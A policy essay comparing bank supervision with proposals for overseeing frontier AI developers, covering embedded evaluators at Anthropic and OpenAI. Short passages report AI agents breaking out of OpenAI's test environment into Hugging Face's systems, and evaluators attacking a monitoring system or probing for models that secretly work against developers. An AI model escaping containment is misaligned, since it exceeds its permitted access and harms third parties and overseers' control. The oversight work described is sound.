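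The bill has made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. By 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of how developers use AI to build new models. Democrats have won both houses of Congress, but the existing bill will lapse in early January unless it passes first.

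Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give private verifiers a smaller role. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have the government do all the examinations itself at first. Government staff would test models, and a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks would examine each developer's safety practices. ARI wants both because model tests can reveal that a company ignored a danger threshold, and examinations can reveal that it never ran a test.

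ARI would allow private verifiers to take part only after the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. At first, a developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk to work alongside the government's examiners. Later, the developer would choose one and the government would assign another, although officials would always carry out some examinations themselves. Verifiers could check whether a developer followed its safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was good enough.

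ARI also tries to keep verifiers from becoming dependent on the companies they check. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers and government teams would rotate. Unlike under Ball's proposal, passing an examination would give a developer no protection in court.

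### Auditing a framework and examining a culture

In the AI version of the Havenbank story, a researcher withdraws a memo about a worrying test result. Suppose the company's safety framework required the test, the team ran it, and the score fell just below the threshold for further action. An auditor checking the company against its framework would find that it had complied. A culture examiner would ask why the researcher withdrew the memo and whether others at the company do the same.

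Thomas's industry body could take on this second task, although he does not propose it. Its permanent staff, compulsory membership, sanctions and process for agreeing on remedies would together resemble the conditions DNB relies on. It would also need behavioural specialists and a rule broad enough to cover how a company handles dissent. If the industry refused to write such a rule, the supervisor could demand one. FINRA itself looked at culture in 2016, when it asked a number of broker-dealers how they established, communicated and carried out their cultural values.

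Part of Thomas's design might even help the researcher. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee that reports directly to the body's board. Officers who approve safety tests might need a licence from the body, which would make them personally accountable for their approvals and which they would keep if they changed employers. An officer could then take the memo to the committee, and would have less to fear from losing the job.

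But the body's link to the industry could make people less candid. A developer that contested a culture finding could eventually appeal to a board that includes members elected by its rivals. Those members might then read about disputes among the developer's leaders or doubts about an unreleased model. An industry body that examined culture would therefore need to keep industry members out of such cases, leaving appeals to the independent members or the government supervisor.

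ARI's standing government team could also examine culture, because it would already be looking at safety practices and would have no ties to rival developers. The private verifiers in the same blueprint would be badly placed to do this, because they would check compliance with a published standard and each would be accredited separately for areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A habit of dropping objections could affect every area, yet each verifier might see only a single missing memo. Frequent rotation would also make it harder for the government team or the verifiers to win staff's trust.

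Ball's certifiers could study culture, since he wants oversight to cover a company's research practices and internal processes. But developers with the worst habits would have the least reason to submit to a certifier that examined those habits. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could choose their own methods, but a verifier that ignored culture might keep its licence for years, because the catastrophes that would expose its mistake are rare.

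The annual audits in Illinois and the external audits under the White House agreement are the least suited to supervising culture. Both are meant to check whether a company's safeguards work, and neither gives an auditor an obvious reason to ask why a researcher stopped objecting. They could still help a culture supervisor decide where to look. If a developer kept failing the same audit, the supervisor would have a reason to investigate, as DNB had when a midsize firm had repeated compliance trouble.

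## The case against copying bank supervision

Bank-style supervision of AI developers, whether by government or an industry body, would borrow from a practice that failed badly in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had its own team of federal examiners who could read its files and question its managers, and their agency could punish it. The bank still collapsed, two days after announcing a loss.

### Silicon Valley Bank

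Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, customers holding most of the money had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Rates rose sharply in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed it on 10 March.

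The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work that spring. It found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings (formal notices of problems to fix) when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 while repeatedly noting weak risk management, and did not downgrade the rating until August 2022. They also spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixes, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

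Some of the problems were behavioural. Directors often treated examiners' findings as a compliance exercise, and one director told examiners that controls always lag growth. When the bank breached its own limit on interest-rate risk, managers changed the assumptions in their model instead of reducing the risk. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Daniel Tarullo, 2026) adds that the bank had no chief risk officer for most of its final year. DNB's specialists would have found many problems to raise with this board. But the Federal Reserve's examiners had already told the bank in May 2022 that its risk management was not effective. A supervisor can apparently recognise a firm's bad habits and have the power to act, but still wait too long.

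Defenders of supervision can reply that the Federal Reserve had organised it poorly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published two reports with the main title *Bank Supervision* in 2024. The March report found that the procedures for turning a concern into an enforcement action were often unclear. The November report notes that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standard for corporate governance and risk management, which may have delayed tougher action. Congress could give an AI supervisor clear procedures and an enforceable standard from the start, along with deadlines for acting on a finding.

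The examiners' reasons for waiting are still disputed. Staff told the 2023 reviewers that they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement on the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In September, Bowman (2026) announced the first results of a new review in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, the new reviewers concluded that staff knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They blamed unclear authority and a long-standing culture of risk aversion among the examiners, and found that the rule changes that began in 2018 and the directives of a former vice chair for supervision were not at fault.

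That former official is presumably Randal Quarles, who held the post when the rules changed. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reported that Quarles has worked for Starling, the firm that conducted the review and published *Supervisors on Supervision*. Senators objected to the connection in a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as a quick internal exercise with a narrow scope. Neither review is disinterested, but they agree that examiners saw serious problems and acted too slowly.

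### Why examiners hold back

Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, doubts that clearer procedures would be enough. An examiner whose superiors dismiss her concern loses standing with colleagues, and if the bank hears about it, its managers may stop listening to her. Tarullo has asked many supervisors why the fear of a bank failure does not outweigh these risks. They generally answered that a failure is unlikely and some way off, while trouble with their own agency would be immediate. Havenbank's chief risk officer had a similar reason to withdraw her memo.

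Stricter agency heads may not improve supervision. Conscientious heads tell examiners which dangers to look for, the list gets longer, and examiners protect themselves by working through it. They then have less time for unlisted dangers, and they may pester banks about trivial matters that are on the list. An official quoted by Starling Insights describes the same instinct to "check every box" after the 2023 failures. This is a problem for the AI proposals, which rely on supervisors to notice dangers that legislators did not foresee.

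Outsiders rarely notice lax supervision. A bank that finds its examiners too harsh can complain to their superiors or to Congress, but no one can complain about a risk that examiners missed. Even when regulators see a danger, they may get little support. In 2006 American agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties protested that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many after large losses on such loans. An AI supervisor who delayed a popular model could expect similar protests.

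An AI supervisor would have only about five developers to cover, so it could organise all its work the way the Federal Reserve supervises the eight American banks that matter most to the global financial system, if it could find the experts. The Fed built this more elaborate system after the 2008 crisis. Committees bring examiners together with economists and market specialists. Examiners can raise a half-formed worry informally, sometimes before they mention it to the bank, so they risk less if colleagues disagree. Tarullo thinks the system is better placed to find hidden risks, although some participants told him it had become rigid. He sees no realistic way to staff it for thousands of banks.

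This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because agency heads can't fully check what their examiners have failed to notice. The objection therefore applies to supervision in general. Tarullo still wants to keep bank supervision, which he considers fairly effective most of the time but prone to occasional, sometimes spectacular, failure. Governments can contain some of the damage from a bank failure, as American officials did in 2023 when they guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits, but they could not recall a dangerous model once a thief had copied it. A sceptic can agree with Tarullo about banks and still find that record too poor for AI. But auditors and developers' own safety teams will miss things too, so this is a better argument against relying on supervision alone than against having it.

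### What bank examinations achieve

Bank failures are a biased sample, because nobody hears about the banks that examiners saved. Researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing large numbers of banks. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a February conference, summarises two such papers.

*Supervising Failing Banks* found that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail. Examinations make banks recognise losses sooner, and enforcement actions restrain risk-taking and payouts to shareholders. Earlier intervention reduces the cost to the deposit insurer but makes credit harder to get. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* found that examiners add information that outsiders cannot get from public data, especially when they work on site. It also found that examiners are more permissive when the economy is growing, which is when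 banks tend to take on the risks that hurt them later.

According to the slides, weaknesses in governance and management often appear before financial stress. This supports DNB's reason for examining behaviour, though neither paper tested examinations like DNB's. The slides do not include the size of any of these effects. The Bank Policy Institute, which co-hosted the conference, represents the largest American banks and has no obvious reason to present an overly favourable view of their examiners.

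Tarullo similarly reads the wider research as suggesting, on the whole, that supervision has made banks safer, although results differ and most of the researchers have ties to the agencies, which control access to confidential ratings. But he doubts supervision is effective enough to offset serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules. Three of the 30 largest American banks failed in quick succession in 2023, although they had mostly been complying.

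The finding about information probably applies to AI developers, whose internal test results and disagreements are at least as hard to see from outside as a bank's loans. The finding about restraint is less certain to apply. Researchers could establish it by comparing outcomes, because banks report losses and sometimes fail. An AI supervisor might work for years without learning whether its interventions had prevented anything.

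### Private discretion and presidential control

Bank examiners get much of what they want through advice that has no legal force but that banks usually follow. If a bank complies without challenging the advice, a court has nothing to review. The secrecy of supervision also creates suspicion. According to an official in the Starling Insights collection, when cryptocurrency firms lost their bank accounts, the banks blamed the regulators, who could not answer in public because of confidentiality rules.

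An AI supervisor would have even more discretion than today's bank examiners. In Tarullo's account, capital rules now reflect how much risk society will accept in exchange for lending, and examiners mainly stop banks from undermining that choice. In the 1960s, before there were binding capital rules, supervisors in effect made the choice themselves, case by case. AI supervisors would have to do the same unless legislators first specified how safe a developer must be.

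Political appointees can also change supervision without changing any rule. They can tell staff to ease off, or they can demand so much proof that few cases proceed. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation". In June 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened the president's control over such appointees when it struck down, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the law that protected heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The ruling formally covers only that agency, but Tarullo expects its reasoning to apply to bank regulators other than the Federal Reserve.

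In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of a long tradition of independent monetary policy. But it declined in a footnote to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. Congress therefore probably could not protect an AI supervisor by placing it inside the Federal Reserve.

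Bank regulators had begun to follow the administration's wishes before these rulings. They have moved to narrow the legal standard for imprudent conduct, and under the Federal Reserve's new ratings a bank with deficient governance can still count as well managed. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, senators cite reports that Bowman may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained. These are allegations, but an AI supervisor would clearly face a similar danger, because the heads of the largest developers already deal directly with the White House and could complain there.

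A hostile president might also use supervision against a particular company, and culture findings would be especially useful for this. One official in the Starling Insights collection argues that supervisors must be able to demand the replacement of senior people, with safeguards against arbitrariness. If a president disliked an AI developer's chief executive, the supervisor could report that the executive dominates the board, which may be true and would be hard to disprove, and privately press for his removal.

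The best reply is that presidents can put pressure on developers without a supervisor, as the administration did with Anthropic and OpenAI this summer. A statute could at least require written reasons and a right of appeal. It could also require a record of every decision to overrule an examiner, as Tarullo recommends for banks. These safeguards would make abuse easier to prove later, but they would not stop a president from dismissing an agency head who refused to cooperate. In the United States, this objection therefore counts against government supervision in general. It is weaker against published rules, because an agency usually has to change those in public. It is also weaker in countries whose regulators are still independent.

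### What banks receive in return

In exchange for supervision, banks get deposit insurance from the government and loans from the central bank when they run short of cash. Insured depositors have little reason to care whether their bank is reckless, so the government has to monitor it on the public's behalf. AI developers receive no comparable protection, so a sceptic can argue that the government has a weaker claim to examine them and that they have less reason to accept supervision.

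Public support also gives bank supervisors leverage. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance. Regulators can delay a merger over doubts about a bank's management, and banks often work much harder to resolve old complaints when they want a merger approved. An AI supervisor would have to find other ways to make developers cooperate.

But American bank supervision is older than this safety net. States began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863, about seventy years before federal deposit insurance. In return for supervision, national banks still received a charter and the right to issue notes that people used as money. Wills's licence to train a frontier model resembles that charter, but it would restrict something developers can already do, so they would probably see it as a loss.

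Tarullo's second reason for regulating banks is that a bank's failure hurts people who never dealt with it, and its owners have no reason to take those losses into account. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, even if they receive no public subsidy, if their models could cause serious harm to outsiders.

Governments also cannot assume that uninsured customers will watch a company closely. Silicon Valley Bank's large depositors stood to lose a great deal, and analysts knew about the losses on its bonds, yet most depositors seemed unconcerned until the bank announced that it needed more capital. An AI developer's customers would find it even harder to judge the safety of unreleased models.

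The lack of an exchange is therefore mainly a design problem. Legislators would have to compel developers to accept supervision or offer them something they want in return. Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits comes closest to this, but a supervisor that granted it would have to be willing to withdraw it.

### A store of secrets

Wills acknowledges that a supervisor's files would attract hackers. The files might list unrepaired weaknesses in every frontier model, whereas a break-in at one developer would expose only that company's secrets. Culture examinations would add interview notes, which could identify researchers who distrust their managers or feel ignored. Those names would help a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits.

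The supervisor could avoid holding much of the technical material by inspecting models at the company, as Bennett recommends. Culture examiners would need even less of it, because they would not have to record how to defeat a safeguard to establish that managers had dismissed a warning about it.

Interview notes are harder to handle. If examiners left them at the company, managers might find a way to read them, so employees would have good reason to keep quiet. If examiners destroyed them after each inspection, they would lose some of the knowledge that makes a continuing relationship useful. The supervisor would need its own small, well-protected archive, with names stored separately from the notes. The security objection is a reason to limit what the supervisor keeps. It applies equally to private verifiers, and if several examined the same developer, each would have files to protect.

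## Whether voluntary access can become continuing supervision

American and British officials still lack the powers that Wills and others would give an AI supervisor, but developers have begun inviting outsiders to work inside their companies. Culture supervision needs a relationship that continues from year to year, and this voluntary access might develop into one. For decades the Bank of England supervised British banks mostly by custom, and Parliament created a general system of bank licensing only in 1979.

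### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, test models under agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary and says it was among the first to sign such agreements. CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. These provided for access to major new models before and after release. In a typical test, institute staff try to get an unreleased model to help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, and tell the developer what they found. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model or the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed the results.

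The institutes have some of what a culture supervisor needs. They are public bodies with permanent staff, they don't depend on developers for their budgets, and they can plan on testing next year's models. But they mostly deal with the model and see little of the people who made it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluations so far have tested models through a remote interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. A tester working this way might discover that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but not that a researcher had warned about it and then let the matter drop.

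Private evaluators who test models remotely are in a weaker position, because they also have to bargain for time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, states in AEF-1, its standard for minimum evaluation conditions, that evaluations often need 20 business days or more. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted the standard, which obliges them to answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio could therefore tell the public that it had been short of time, but it could not make OpenAI give it more.

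### From visits to desks

An embedded evaluator gets much closer to a developer's staff. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents by attacking it. METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and said it hoped to do more such exercises. Unlike bank examiners, it has to rely on developers to volunteer, and it invited those interested to get in touch.

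METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader but shallower exercise that METR ran at about the same time, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire that METR had designed. Voluntary access can therefore cover most American frontier developers at once, at least when the evaluator asks for a limited amount.

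OpenAI hosted its first on-site investigation after an accident. In July, AI agents that it was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI initially gave them two days, then agreed to two more visits to clarify questions and address gaps in the material, for a total of six days. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable. The return visits are a good sign, since the investigators needed more access and got it, although OpenAI was free to refuse.

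Two developers then promised more permanent access in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company on 12 September to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, later promised evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

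Anthropic's first appointment was awkward because the evaluator also helps to sell Anthropic's products. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, which Anthropic published on 18 September 2026, named the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's staff may be honest, but a partner at the firm who received a draft damaging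 to Anthropic would know that it put other contracts at risk.

The White House accord of 29 September made some of this a shared pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could apparently keep that promise by hiring an auditor for a yearly review, without having anyone stationed in its offices.

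### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team may publish without Anthropic's prior approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, which is for narrower reviews.

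Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about technical assessments. A small team would be less of a problem for culture examinations like DNB's, which follow one large decision closely rather than trying to cover everything. But the METR team has plenty of technical work to do, and nobody seems to have asked it to study how Anthropic's managers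 respond to bad news.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes their terms at length. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to assess how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles a contractor more than an examiner.

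The terms on talking to staff matter most for culture. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

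In the AI version of the Havenbank story, a researcher withdrew her memo about a worrying test result. At Anthropic she could mention the result to someone from METR over lunch, but at OpenAI, unless she was already on the approved list, the company would learn that she wanted to talk before she had said anything of substance. She might also remember that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October after a dispute over sharing information with outsiders, so she would probably keep quiet.

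OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. They may deepen, since Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. But thezvi is right that, for now, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week, accusing it of an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The assessors OpenAI had just invited in would have no particular reason to investigate that accusation.

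Charnock and colleagues recommend arrangements much closer to culture supervision, although they write mainly about the risks of AI that developers use internally. Their evaluators would interview staff and attend meetings to learn how people really decide on releases and handle incidents, and whether this differs from the written procedure. The evaluators would also check whether anyone reviews the alarms from monitoring systems. Charnock and colleagues warn developers that employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have never raised with management. They list this among the problems of protecting secrets, but a culture supervisor would regard hearing such concerns as one of the main reasons to be on site.

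Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator may later work for a competitor. But some remedies would make employees less candid with evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that one option under discussion was to have a developer's employees observe the evaluators at work. Few people would describe their manager's habits with a colleague listening. Cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a rival, which Charnock and colleagues also suggest, would protect secrets without this effect.

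### How custom became law at banks

British banking shows that a supervisor can work for a long time without much law. Before 1979, the Bank of England supervised established banks largely by talking to them. A small office studied their figures, and its head regularly met senior bankers for frank conversations. The Bank of England Act 1946 allowed the Bank to request information from banks and, with the Treasury's authority, to give them directions. The Bank never gave a direction, and bankers usually followed its informal suggestions.

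They took it partly because the Bank decided whose bills (short-term promises to pay) it would buy. A bank that lost the Bank's good opinion would find it harder to do business in London, so the arrangement was only partly voluntary.

The custom did not cover the secondary banks, a fringe of newer lenders that grew up in the early 1970s, borrowing for short periods and lending heavily against property. Late in 1973 one of them, London and County Securities, ran into trouble, and depositors withdrew money from others like it. The Bank of England had to organise a rescue, known as the lifeboat, with the large clearing banks. The Banking Act 1979 then made it illegal to take deposits from the public without the Bank's authorisation. The crisis was not the only cause of the Act, since a European directive of 1977 required Britain to license banks in any case.

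Even then, Parliament left the most reputable firms under a lighter regime. Supervision of "recognised" banks stayed largely informal, while lesser "licensed" firms faced stricter formal powers. One of the recognised banks, Johnson Matthey Bankers, made disastrous loans and had to be rescued in 1984. The Banking Act 1987 abolished the distinction. Legislators might run a similar risk if they supervise the most cooperative AI developer more lightly than others.

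American banks also supervised each other by agreement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another before the United States had its modern central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the result, and suspended or expelled it if it failed. According to the paper, supervision under statute later replaced this arrangement. But state and federal examiners were visiting banks throughout this period, so the clearing house never did the work alone. Suspension and expulsion were also powerful sanctions, because a bank that couldn't clear payments could hardly function. In the panic of 1907, the worst runs struck trust companies, most of which were not members, and Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later.

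In London and New York, then, agreement governed the insiders but could not reach the firms outside, and lawmakers acted after the public had seen the damage. Both supervisors could also withhold something valuable, which METR cannot. METR can refuse to assess a developer, or it can publish a critical report. Either would embarrass a company seeking investors, but neither would stop it from training its next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

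The Hugging Face break-in has so far had a smaller effect than the secondary banking crisis. It helped produce the September commitments but has not led to a federal statute. Waiting for a larger accident to prompt one would be reckless, because a rescue like the Bank of England's "lifeboat" for banks could not recover a stolen model.

### Publication, contract, statute

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a deliberate way to move from voluntary access to continuing supervision. They want developers to say publicly who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, who outside the company checks that decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check them. An acceptable answer must name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and identify a power to stop that somebody has used or tested,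 or else admit that nobody has.

Each company could begin on its own by publishing who holds which powers, how long each new model took to build, and how long an independent team took to check it. It could also keep a record of important decisions, including who objected beforehand and whether the objection changed anything, and publish a summary without the objectors' names. None of this would require a company to reveal technical secrets or slow down, so the first to publish would lose little to its rivals.

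The next step would be a contract establishing an independent team inside each developer, paid for from a pool funded by all participating developers. The contract would set out how a concern moves from a senior employee to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit for each step. It would also let a senior person who doesn't report to the chief executive stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. This power would take effect only once enough developers had signed, so that none of them bound itself alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators provides only access, without independent funding, a known process for escalating concerns, or the power to act.

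They do not expect a contract to last. A developer facing a stop that might set it back years could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad, just when the contract mattered most. A statute would have to follow, with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. In the meantime, the contract would give evaluators experience and get companies used to being checked.

The order is sensible, and the decision record would be very useful for culture work. DNB's examiners have to reconstruct a decision from minutes and memories. A record made beforehand would show when objections kept disappearing. But the evidence that one step would lead to the next is weak. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the ship's quarantine, and finds that almost all began as a single rule. The list includes only mechanisms that survived, so it leaves out voluntary codes that companies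 signed and forgot, and there may be many more of those. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on decision-review tools of the kind they recommend.

Voluntary measures can also become a substitute for continuing supervision. A developer that publishes an impressive map of its powers may find it easier to argue that a law is unnecessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee this and propose that an independent body publicly declare which answers fall short. That body does not exist yet, and the developers with the poorest answers would have little reason to help set it up.

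### What a visit would have to become

Of the arrangements developers have publicly offered, METR's desks at Anthropic come closest to a continuing relationship, but they still differ from supervision in several ways.

The first requirement is that evaluators stay long enough to see more than one important decision. In six weeks or four months they may follow only one release, so they cannot tell whether managers who dismissed a warning behaved better months later. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, and cite the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Evaluators who stay for years may become too sympathetic to the developer, so the paper suggests that colleagues based outside the developer periodically review their findings.

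Evaluators also need the right to return without waiting for an invitation. A company that decides each time whether to invite them back can choose moments when it expects good news, and evaluators who want another invitation have a reason to be gentle. METR has disclosed a mild version of this problem. It takes no payment from AI companies, but says that its access to unreleased models and free computing power encourages it to stay on cordial terms with them. A contract could let the evaluator decide when to return. It should not let the company withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings, an option that Charnock and colleagues mention as a way to reassure developers.

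Follow-up would make the earlier visits worthwhile. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make a senior employee responsible for responding to the findings, publish which recommendations it accepts, and report on its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. This process suits technical fixes, which evaluators can test. Changes in behaviour are harder to confirm, so culture examiners would have to watch the next difficult decision, as DNB does, and ask the people involved whether anyone had objected.

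Independence from the company's consent is the hardest thing to obtain. A contract could provide some of it by running for several years, allowing termination only for stated reasons, and having an outside body choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. A developer that signed would find it costly and embarrassing to dismiss the evaluators, but it could still do so, and one that never signed would not have to explain itself to anyone. Only a statute can deal with a further risk, raised by Charnock and colleagues, that voluntary assessments may penalise well-meaning companies, whose faults become public while other companies' faults stay hidden.

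The coming months will provide some evidence of whether voluntary access is becoming continuing supervision. Transluce's second assessment should begin in early 2027, and Apollo's four months should end by the spring. If OpenAI lets both return and talk to more employees, or to any employee they choose, its promise to deepen these relationships will look more credible. If it replaces them with new assessors on similarly short terms, each team will have to learn about the company from scratch. It would also be encouraging if Google, Meta or SpaceXAI gave outsiders comparable access, or if a developer accepted an evaluator that somebody else had chosen.

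Anthropic will face its own test the first time METR publishes findings that harm the company. If the report delays a profitable release, and a year later the same team still has the same access and is checking whether the company has changed, that would be good evidence of a continuing relationship at one developer. The relationship would still fall short of supervision, because Anthropic's next chief executive could end it.

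## Legal powers to obtain information, documents and interviews

Anthropic's next chief executive could end METR's access to the company, but not that of examiners with a legal right to it. A legislature creating that right would have to decide what examiners may demand. For work like DNB's, they would need to read board papers and internal messages, see staff surveys and run their own, interview people at every level in private, and sit in on meetings.

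Examiners would learn something different from each of these about the AI researcher who withdrew her memo on a worrying test result. The memo would not appear in the board papers, but it might survive in her messages, next to a manager's reply that it was unhelpful. A survey could show whether her colleagues also keep quiet, and at the next release meeting examiners could watch how managers respond to an objection. But only the researcher can explain why she withdrew the memo, and she is unlikely to do so with her manager in the room.

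### What bank examiners can demand

Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, whose core wording dates from 1864, examiners of American national banks may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. Section 1820 gives similar powers to the federal bank regulators generally. They may take sworn testimony on "any matter in respect to the affairs or ownership" of a bank, and must conduct a full on-site examination at least once a year, with some exceptions, according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). The parallel statute for foreign banks, in GovInfo's copy, lets the agencies subpoena witnesses during an examination.

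Examiners seldom need to question bankers under oath. Most interviews are ordinary conversations, which bankers agree to partly because they know that refusing could lead to a subpoena. Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is also a federal crime.

A less obvious provision, 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), protects legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. If a bank showed an outsider its lawyers' frank memo about a failed control, it would usually lose the privilege, and customers suing the bank could demand a copy. Under § 1828(x), a bank that gives the memo to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everybody else. The provision does not settle whether the bank has to hand over the memo. Regulators claim that the bank must, and many bank lawyers disagree.

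AI developers have no equivalent protection. OpenAI, which California is suing over its safety practices, would have good reason to withhold from a supervisor anything its lawyers had written if the state could then obtain it.

Under section 165 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, regulators can send a firm a written notice demanding any information or documents they reasonably require for their work. Under section 166, they can have an outside expert, called a skilled person, report on some part of the firm, normally at the firm's expense. Firms do not have to hand over legally privileged material.

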